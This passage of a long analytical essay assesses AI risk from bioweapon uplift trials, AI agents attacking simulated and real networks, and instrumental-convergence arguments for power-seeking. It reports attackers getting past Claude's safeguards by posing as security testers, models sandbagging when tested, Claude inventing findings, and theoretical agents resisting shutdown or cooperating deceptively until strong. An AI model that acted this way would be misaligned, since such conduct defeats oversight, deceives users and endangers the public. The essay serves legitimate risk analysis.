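Taken literally, this means the models made people about a fifth less likely to succeed. But if just two more people in the model group had finished, the figure would have been 1.18 and the models would have appeared to help. A confidence interval expresses this fragility as a range. The usual approximation starts with the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

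standard error = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Nearly all of it comes from 1/4 and 1/5, the terms for the nine people who succeeded. The 144 who failed add almost no precision. For a 95% interval, one multiplies and divides the ratio by e raised to the power 1.96 × 0.65, which is about 3.6:

0.79 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.22

0.79 × 3.6 ≈ 2.8

Hong and colleagues used a more accurate method and got 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, those limits are:

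6.6% × 0.24 ≈ 1.6%

6.6% × 2.62 ≈ 17%

Among 1,000 similar beginners, 66 would succeed with the internet alone, and the data are compatible with anything from 16 to about 170 succeeding with a model. The result is "not significant" because that range includes 66, but the range also includes a large effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial, which they had planned around many more successes, had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would have ruled out a doubling, because its interval for the odds ratio would have been roughly 0.5 to 1.2.

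The team then combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data, but the team designed it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned test. The results most naturally suggest a modest benefit, and they give little support to the idea that mid-2025 models gave beginners the skills of a virologist.

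### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Similar volunteers gain far more from models on written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of written biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the volunteers were failing to get the models' best answers or overruling good ones.

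The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on physical skill. A person has to measure tiny volumes, keep everything sterile and notice when cells look unhealthy, and text is a poor way to teach any of this. Mistakes also take longer to correct in a laboratory than in an exam. Repeating a contaminated experiment can take days, and the volunteers had only 39 four-hour sessions.

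Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the volunteers' conversations and notebooks and found another cause. One of the central tasks began with a choice of materials and method that people could make entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, but only 33 used the right ones, and only 29 of those also used the right method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the requests as correct, and since only 12 people finished the task, poor lab technique seemed to have stopped the other 44. But many of the 56 had requested several items, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

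The success rate at the bench therefore looks quite different:

12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The models had often given people bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had started correctly and 41% of them had finished, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may have been more careful than the rest, and so better at lab work too. Still, the reanalysis makes the original result much less reassuring, because newer models would be expected to give better advice.

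Other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that people use the phrase "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure nobody has documented. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which large numbers of students learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

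About 94% of Active Site's volunteers failed in a well-equipped laboratory, which counts against this view. But the trial's 39 four-hour sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four working weeks, and an attacker could take a year. The trial is therefore compatible with Jia and colleagues' claim about how quickly people learn. Their claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills is harder to check, because nobody can safely publish the evidence that would settle it.

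Those who think physical steps will remain the bottleneck can also point to the steps the trial left out. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and its volunteers never had to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials, complete the whole project in secret, and then release the result. Some of these obstacles are weaker than they sound. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying what, but Transformer reported in early 2026 that no American law required them to.

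History also gives the sceptics some support. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have only ever been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. This suggests that few people with the skill have the motive, but it doesn't answer Amodei's worry about people who already have the motive.

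### The trials of 2026

The largest trial of planning so far came from Amazon in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people across four kinds of weapon. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people. One group of 45 wrote a plan using a search engine and revised it the next day with an unreleased model. A second group of 45 had only the search engine, and a third group of 49 had the model from the start.

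A gain counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise. The model gave no material uplift for biological weapons, which had the least concerning results of the four kinds of weapon. It did give material uplift for radiological weapons, but Amazon says it no longer did so after extra training and filtering.

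The standard is strict, so it could miss a real but moderate effect. But the design should have made the model look more useful than it was, because people tend to improve a plan when they get a second day to work on it, even without a model, and no group revised its plans without one. The result for biology still fell short of the standard. The finding is fairly good evidence about this model and these planners. The model's developer has an interest in such a result, although it also reported the unwelcome one about radiological weapons.

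Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) provides much weaker evidence. The company, which develops AI models, had beginners write plans with either its new model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and experts checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. The sample was small, and one participant's score was far from the rest. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to beginners, but the trial was too small to rule out a fair amount of uplift. The company was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

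People with training may be a greater concern than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, suggests that users with basic university biology may benefit more because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Anthropic found a significant effect in a 2026 trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, who scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written virology task with its models and 0.37 with the internet alone. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No large trial has compared experts' laboratory work with and without a model, which is a serious gap because experts already have the hands-on skills that beginners lack.

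Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

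*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a trial of Mythos 5.2, released in November, in which expert teams had 16 hours to work on stand-ins for the research behind a novel weapon. Graders estimated that the same reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, or about seven times as long. The estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. No Mythos 5.2 report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the originality of its ideas and the importance of some technical details. The estimate of time saved may be too high. The feasibility scores are more informative, because they suggest that the model speeds up reading and calculation much more than it improves judgment.

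*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model may deliberately do worse in an uplift trial if it recognises that it is being tested, so a low score could understate its ability.

### Safeguards and their price

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Biology questions are hard to filter because one about treating a disease can look very much like one about spreading it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company changed Fable 5's filters so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology conversations. The filters still block virology and toxicology questions whose answers could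 be used to help or to harm. Anthropic kept these limits because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift".

A month later Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company blocked them without any law requiring it to. Such research is far less serious than an attempted attack, but these users were scientists, while most of the published trials have tested beginners.

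Safeguards like these work only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

### From a deadly outbreak to extinction

Amazon's trial used a threshold of 100 casualties, and the world's population is about 80 million times larger. Active Site's tasks resembled rebuilding a virus that already exists. Existing diseases can destroy a society without killing everyone in it. Transformer cites an estimate that between 1519 and 1520 a disease brought by Europeans killed five to eight million Aztecs, who had no immunity to it. More than a million people in Mexico still speak the Aztecs' language.

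In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future version of Active Site's trial found an uplift of 5, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as likely. This is presumably because beginners are only one source of that risk and most of them don't want to harm anyone.

The chance of extinction by this route is a product:

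chance of extinction = chance of an outbreak × chance that the outbreak kills everyone

If the chance of an outbreak is 1% a year and the chance that an outbreak causes extinction is one in 100,000, the risk of extinction is one in ten million a year. Doubling the number of outbreaks raises that risk to one in five million. An extra outbreak every hundred years might kill millions of people, which is reason enough for the safeguards, but it would barely change the risk of extinction.

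AI could make a much larger difference to the second factor. An outbreak that killed everyone would almost certainly need a disease unlike any in nature, and the disease would have to reach the isolated communities whose survival RAND's team thought decisive. Trials in which beginners copy a known virus can't measure progress towards such an outbreak. The closest published evidence is the low feasibility scores in Anthropic's exercise with expert teams.

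## What AI systems have done in computer attacks

An AI agent can carry out a computer attack from start to finish, whereas a beginner who uses a chatbot to make a weapon still has to do the laboratory work. Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its help with weapons, because they can build a copy of a company's network and let the model attack it. Baum included hacking on his checklist in 2024 and found only models that helped human hackers. Two models can now each break into a well-protected test network without human help, typically for less than $500.

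### How a test network measures an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. In its earlier ranges, AISI explains, experts arranged computers, services and security flaws into a chain of steps. An AI agent starts with some access to the network and a goal, such as taking full control of it. Each attempt, called a run, has a fixed allowance of tokens. AISI records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end.

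In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model exploits a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete expert-level exercises of this kind before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A real attack strings dozens of such tasks together, which AISI tests with ranges, or simulated networks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

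A small gain in reliability can have a large effect on a chain this long. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting through each step, and one failure ends the run:

chance of finishing = p^32

Finishing 30% of runs requires p to be about 96.3%, and finishing 60% requires about 98.4%. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the doubling from 30% to 60% could easily be chance. The same version's 3 successes in 10 on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial systems, are harder to dismiss because no model had completed that range before. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

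These targets were easy compared with a careful company's systems. Nobody was defending them, and agents weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study using its own ranges, concluded that the models of the time were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied between runs, and they fell for decoys and left warning signs when the network had defences.

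### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range follows many practices that experts recommend, and its builders planted no way in, so the agent had to find its own route to administrator control of the research part of the network.

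On December 1, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

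GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that it solves this network at least three times in four, though not proof that it always does. A model with a success rate of p would succeed twelve times in a row with probability p^12, which is below 5% when p is less than about 78%. At $168 a run, an attacker with $10,000 could afford 59 attempts.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. It was small, its software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one of the protections in Windows for technical reasons. It had no real users and no cloud services, which most companies depend on. A setup mistake also let the agents reach protected services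 without first breaking into the outer machines.

The lack of a security team is the most serious of these limits. Defenders would have 15 hours to notice an agent that works for that long, and AISI didn't test whether it could stay hidden. The setup error matters less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed anyway. Some of the omissions made the models look weaker than they might be in use, since a larger budget or human guidance could improve their results.

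A separate test by the security company Irregular gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the model still failed most of the challenges.

None of this shows a model doing something that the best human attackers can't. The models' advantage is that they are cheaper and can be run in large numbers. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took deep control of the networks of two infrastructure organisations, only one of which detected and contained the initial break-in. The networks and their defenders were real, which made this a harder test than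 Zero Energy in the respect that matters most.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its highest level of concern, and AISI's result supports the rating. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition. As with biology, safeguards help little once an open-weight model has the same ability. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking in 2025 and had since narrowed the gap, but it wouldn't predict whether they would match the latest jumps.

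### Attacks on real organisations

Attackers were using agents more than a year before the Zero Energy result. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few break-ins.

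Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as going from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If four hours of machine work need ten minutes of attention, one person can supervise:

240 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 24 jobs at once

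Anthropic worked out the percentage from the pattern and speed of the requests that reached Claude, and it couldn't see what the group did without Claude. The rest of the campaign also depended on work done by people, who built the software that directed the agents and got past Claude's training by posing as security testers. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. They relied mostly on standard tools that any skilled hacker has. The campaign is strong evidence for Carlini's argument about cheap labour, but much weaker evidence that AI had gone beyond human skill.

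*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers had combined agent software meant for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found that the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers. They exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, but the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier.

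On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The bureau named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Without figures, outsiders can't tell how many of these attacks are additional and how many come from existing attackers using new tools.

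ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. It also gives a rough idea of how hard such software is to withdraw. One widely abused tool disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search covering June to late November found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the tool disappeared from GitHub. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers.

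### Weaknesses in cryptography

Breaking into networks one at a time is slower than breaking something that every network uses. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them, so a flaw in a widely used method could affect billions of devices.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key, which is a much bigger loss than it sounds. Breaking a key with n bits of strength takes about 2^n steps, so for a key of 128 bits the saving would be:

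2^128 ÷ 2^64 = 2^64 ≈ 18 billion billion times less work

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day. The discovery therefore endangered no one, and it probably prevented harm, since the review exists to find such flaws before adoption. It also shows that a model can find a serious weakness that specialists had missed. In that narrow sense, the discovery surpasses skilled humans by more than any result from the ranges.

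The two companies' joint statement of December 5, 2026, is harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about other weaknesses that their models had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Skinner reports that the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has warned that AI could threaten current encryption standards. Large technology companies have urged organisations to adopt stronger protection sooner.

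If a widely used cryptographic method failed before its replacement was ready, an attacker could read stored messages or make malicious software look like a genuine update. Organisations that install updates promptly, as experts advise, might be the first victims. The emergency would be very expensive, but it wouldn't give the attacker control of a power station whose operators could disconnect it from the network and run it by hand.

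### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI had caused the failures. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Skinner mentions one exception, a security incident at the Department of Agriculture.

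A cluster like this is less surprising than it looks. Suppose that large, newsworthy outages happen independently and average one a week. The chance of five or more in a particular week is about 0.37%, but a year has 52 weeks:

1 − (1 − 0.0037)^52 ≈ 17%

With these invented figures, such a week would occur by chance in about one year out of six. People who already expect an AI attack will also notice links between failures that they would otherwise ignore.

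AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the failures, through defenders who were trying to make their systems safer. Organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and a hurried repair can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to repairs of this kind.

### From a break-in to a collapse

Even if AI agents could break into almost any network, causing an existential catastrophe would still require them to reach machinery, keep their access while people fought back, and do damage faster than people could repair it.

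In August 2026 US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated programs against the industrial controllers that run pumps and other equipment in the energy, water and farming industries. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies as calling this "an active threat" that could damage equipment and cause safety incidents. They described attackers searching for exposed controllers and developing tools, which falls short of disabling a waterworks. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes this prediction credible, but that plant was simulated, and an engineer at a real plant could intervene by closing a valve by hand.

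Keeping access is a separate skill from gaining it. Zero Energy ended as soon as the agent had administrator control, but a lasting attack would also require keeping that control. Defenders can cut connections, replace passwords and rebuild computers from clean copies, and a blackout would prompt them to start looking for the attacker. An intruder can stay longer by avoiding notice, but only while it does little damage.

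A simple model shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Let a be the share of working power stations that attackers disable each day, r the average number of days a repair takes, and D the share out of action. D settles at the level where daily failures equal daily repairs:

a × (1 − D) = D ÷ r

D = ar ÷ (1 + ar)

If attackers disable 1% of working stations a day, about 3% of stations are down at any time when repairs take three days, and half are down when repairs take 100 days. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Physical damage would take longer to repair, because a new large transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

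The strongest argument that a collapse could happen is that r might not stay constant. Repair crews need fuel, telephones and electricity, so each failure could slow the repair of the others, and attackers might hit all of these at once. Noah Smith's fear about disabled harvesters is part of this argument, because a modern food system has limited reserves. But the model also keeps a, the rate of attack, constant after everyone knows about the attack. In practice a would fall as operators disconnected equipment, unless the attackers kept finding new routes.

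Even a collapse that killed billions of people would leave survivors in places that depend little on electricity. It would also shut down the data centres that the agents run on, the obstacle RAND's team emphasised. Today's attackers have no reason to want this, because thieves and spies need a working economy to steal from. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their goals. The argument that hacking could lead to extinction therefore depends on an attacker with very unusual aims as well as great skill.

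Hacking is more plausible as one part of a takeover than as the whole of one. An AI agent could use stolen money to pay human helpers and stolen messages to learn who might expose it. It could also start hacking without an attacker's orders, since models reached real-world systems during several companies' security tests in the summer of 2026. But controlling a government's computers doesn't make soldiers or officials obey, and no test on a simulated network measures whether an agent could use secret access to gain that obedience.

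### What defenders can do about it

Defenders can lower both a and r. The NCSC says good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. That is encouraging about the attacks of autumn 2026, which mostly used cheaper and weaker models than GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy had many of these protections and was still compromised, so they may not be enough against the strongest models unless people also watch the network. The NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the Zero Energy result changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

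People who maintain software also use AI to find flaws and repair them. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. AISI spent two weeks using models to search a copy of its own research platform for mistakes, and it found and corrected several real ones. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

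Attackers can't use a flaw once it has been repaired, so over many years repairing flaws could favour defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects attackers to have the advantage in the short term, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker can usually try again if an agent makes a mistake, but a hospital may lose access to its patient records. The hospital therefore has good reason to test each repair first, and its systems remain open to attack during the tests.

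## Why almost any goal might give a machine reason to seek power

People chose the targets in the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026, and they had ordinary motives such as money and secrets. A language model that tried to take power for itself would need a motive of its own. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence. More power might help a system achieve a harmless goal, even if the system doesn't hate people or enjoy ruling them. The same is true of so many other goals that we might predict power-seeking without knowing the system's goal.

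### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't play once it is off. It also has reasons to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and to stop anyone from changing its goal to checkers, because it would then play less chess. Copying itself would let it play more games, and improving its own program would let it play better.

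The argument rests on premises that Omohundro explained in a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The system must be able to foresee what its actions will do and must choose those most likely to achieve its goal. He also expects a system that can modify itself to become more consistent over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying for trips without ever ending up better off. A self-improving system would find and remove such flaws until it behaved as if it were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

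Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought they would rarely matter for real systems.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument its best-known form. He first defends his "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. He then lists five intermediate goals that would help with a wide range of final ones: staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

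He qualifies nearly all of them. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might change its own goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from becoming smarter. Resources are worth collecting only if the agent can use them and rivals haven't already taken them. But where resources are easy to get, an agent with even a modest goal could use up a great many. An agent that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would continue unless it had a better use for the resources.

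### From useful resources to harming people

None of the five intermediate goals requires hurting anyone. Bostrom argues that pursuing them could still lead a machine to harm people, because people are made of useful matter and might threaten the machine or its goal. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits. If it calculated that destroying humanity would produce more, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

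Some invented numbers show how this could happen without any change in the goal. Suppose the machine expects to calculate 100 units of digits if it keeps cooperating, 1,000 if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, trying is better when:

p × 1,000 > 100, or p > 10%

The machine would cooperate while it was weak and attack once its chance of success passed 10%, so we could infer little from its early cooperation about what it would do later. But the calculation assumes that the machine has no goal except digits. It also assumes that a takeover would be worth much more to the machine than cooperation, which would not be true for every goal.

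### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of situations, called states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They examine which actions are optimal for most reward functions, so they don't have to assume any particular goal.

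Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on. If it accepts, it ends in a state called "off" and can never leave. If it stays on, it can go to any one of three other end states and remain there. It cares about its average reward over a very long time, so only the end state matters. Now suppose the rewards of the four end states are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward:

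probability that "off" is best = 1/4

probability that the best end state requires staying on = 3/4

The agent usually stays on because three of the four end states where the highest reward might be can be reached only by staying on, not because it values survival in itself. If staying on led to 99 end states and shutting down led to one, the probability that it would stay on would be 99%.

Turner and colleagues' result does not require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 possible orders. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of these orders, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on. They prove that, whatever the original rewards, permanently shutting down can't be optimal in more of the rearrangements than staying on, as long as the agent could otherwise reach at least one other state and remain there.

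The paper's larger example is the video game Pac-Man. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions, avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal in the long run, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

The paper defines the power of a state as how well an optimal policy can do from that state, averaged over the possible reward functions. If rewards in the small example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards. Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the move that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour.

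### What the theorem assumes

The result gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose rewards at random. A company that wants an agent to accept shutdown can try to reward it for doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, although they think it may be hard to find rewards that create no bad incentives.

The result in the example also depends on the agent giving weight to rewards in the distant future. If it weighed only the next state's reward, it would compare the random reward for "off" with that of the state that leads to the other three, and would choose shutdown half the time.

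Optimality is an even stronger assumption, because an optimal policy never overlooks anything. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and the policies they learn "are rarely optimal". Turner and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that their main conclusions apply more widely.

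Training uses rewards to adjust the weights of today's language models, but unlike the agents in the theorem, the finished model doesn't have to treat reward as its goal, or have any single goal. Training episodes also tend to be short. If the office agent gets its reward once it has booked the room, a shutdown afterwards doesn't reduce that reward. It might still learn to avoid shutdown halfway through a task, since an unfinished booking earns no reward. Whether a model learns this, and whether it does the same in other situations, depends on its training.

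Even if a system met all these conditions, the proof would show only a tendency to keep options open, including by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also collect resources at other agents' expense. But they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and the danger to humanity depends on that step.

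### How much random goals would tell us

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires would be a random draw from all possible desires, but he finds that much less follows from this than Bostrom suggested. Something can be useful to have but not worth the effort of getting. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve its mind or gather resources would delay the delivery.

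Using decision theory, Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would be biased in three ways. It would favour actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, actions that keep its present desires. It would also favour choices that lead to more choices later, which is the effect in the four-state example. He finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources.

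Having more choices can even make an agent less likely to choose safety. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, the agent has 11 plans, and only one starts with the safe option. If its random desires made every plan equally likely, and it stuck to its plan, it would start by playing roulette 10 times out of 11.

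Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither. Similarly, an agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do either. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but gives at best weak support to Bostrom's suggestion, in *Superintelligence*, that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine.

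The claim that a rational agent would preserve its goals is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. They may be right about rationality, but training could still produce systems that protect their goals if doing so helped them finish their tasks.

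A defender of Bostrom can reply that real goals won't be random. Companies will build agents to increase profits, win customers and finish projects, and money and computing power help with all of these. Gallow's random draw includes huge numbers of strange desires that nobody would pay for. This is a good reply, and it makes agents much more likely to seek some resources than Gallow's analysis suggests. But developers who choose a goal can also choose limits on how an agent pursues it, so the danger depends on how well training instils those limits.

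### Some power and total power

Most people want money, but few try to rule the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe must show that agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity, not just that they would find power useful or seek some of it. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

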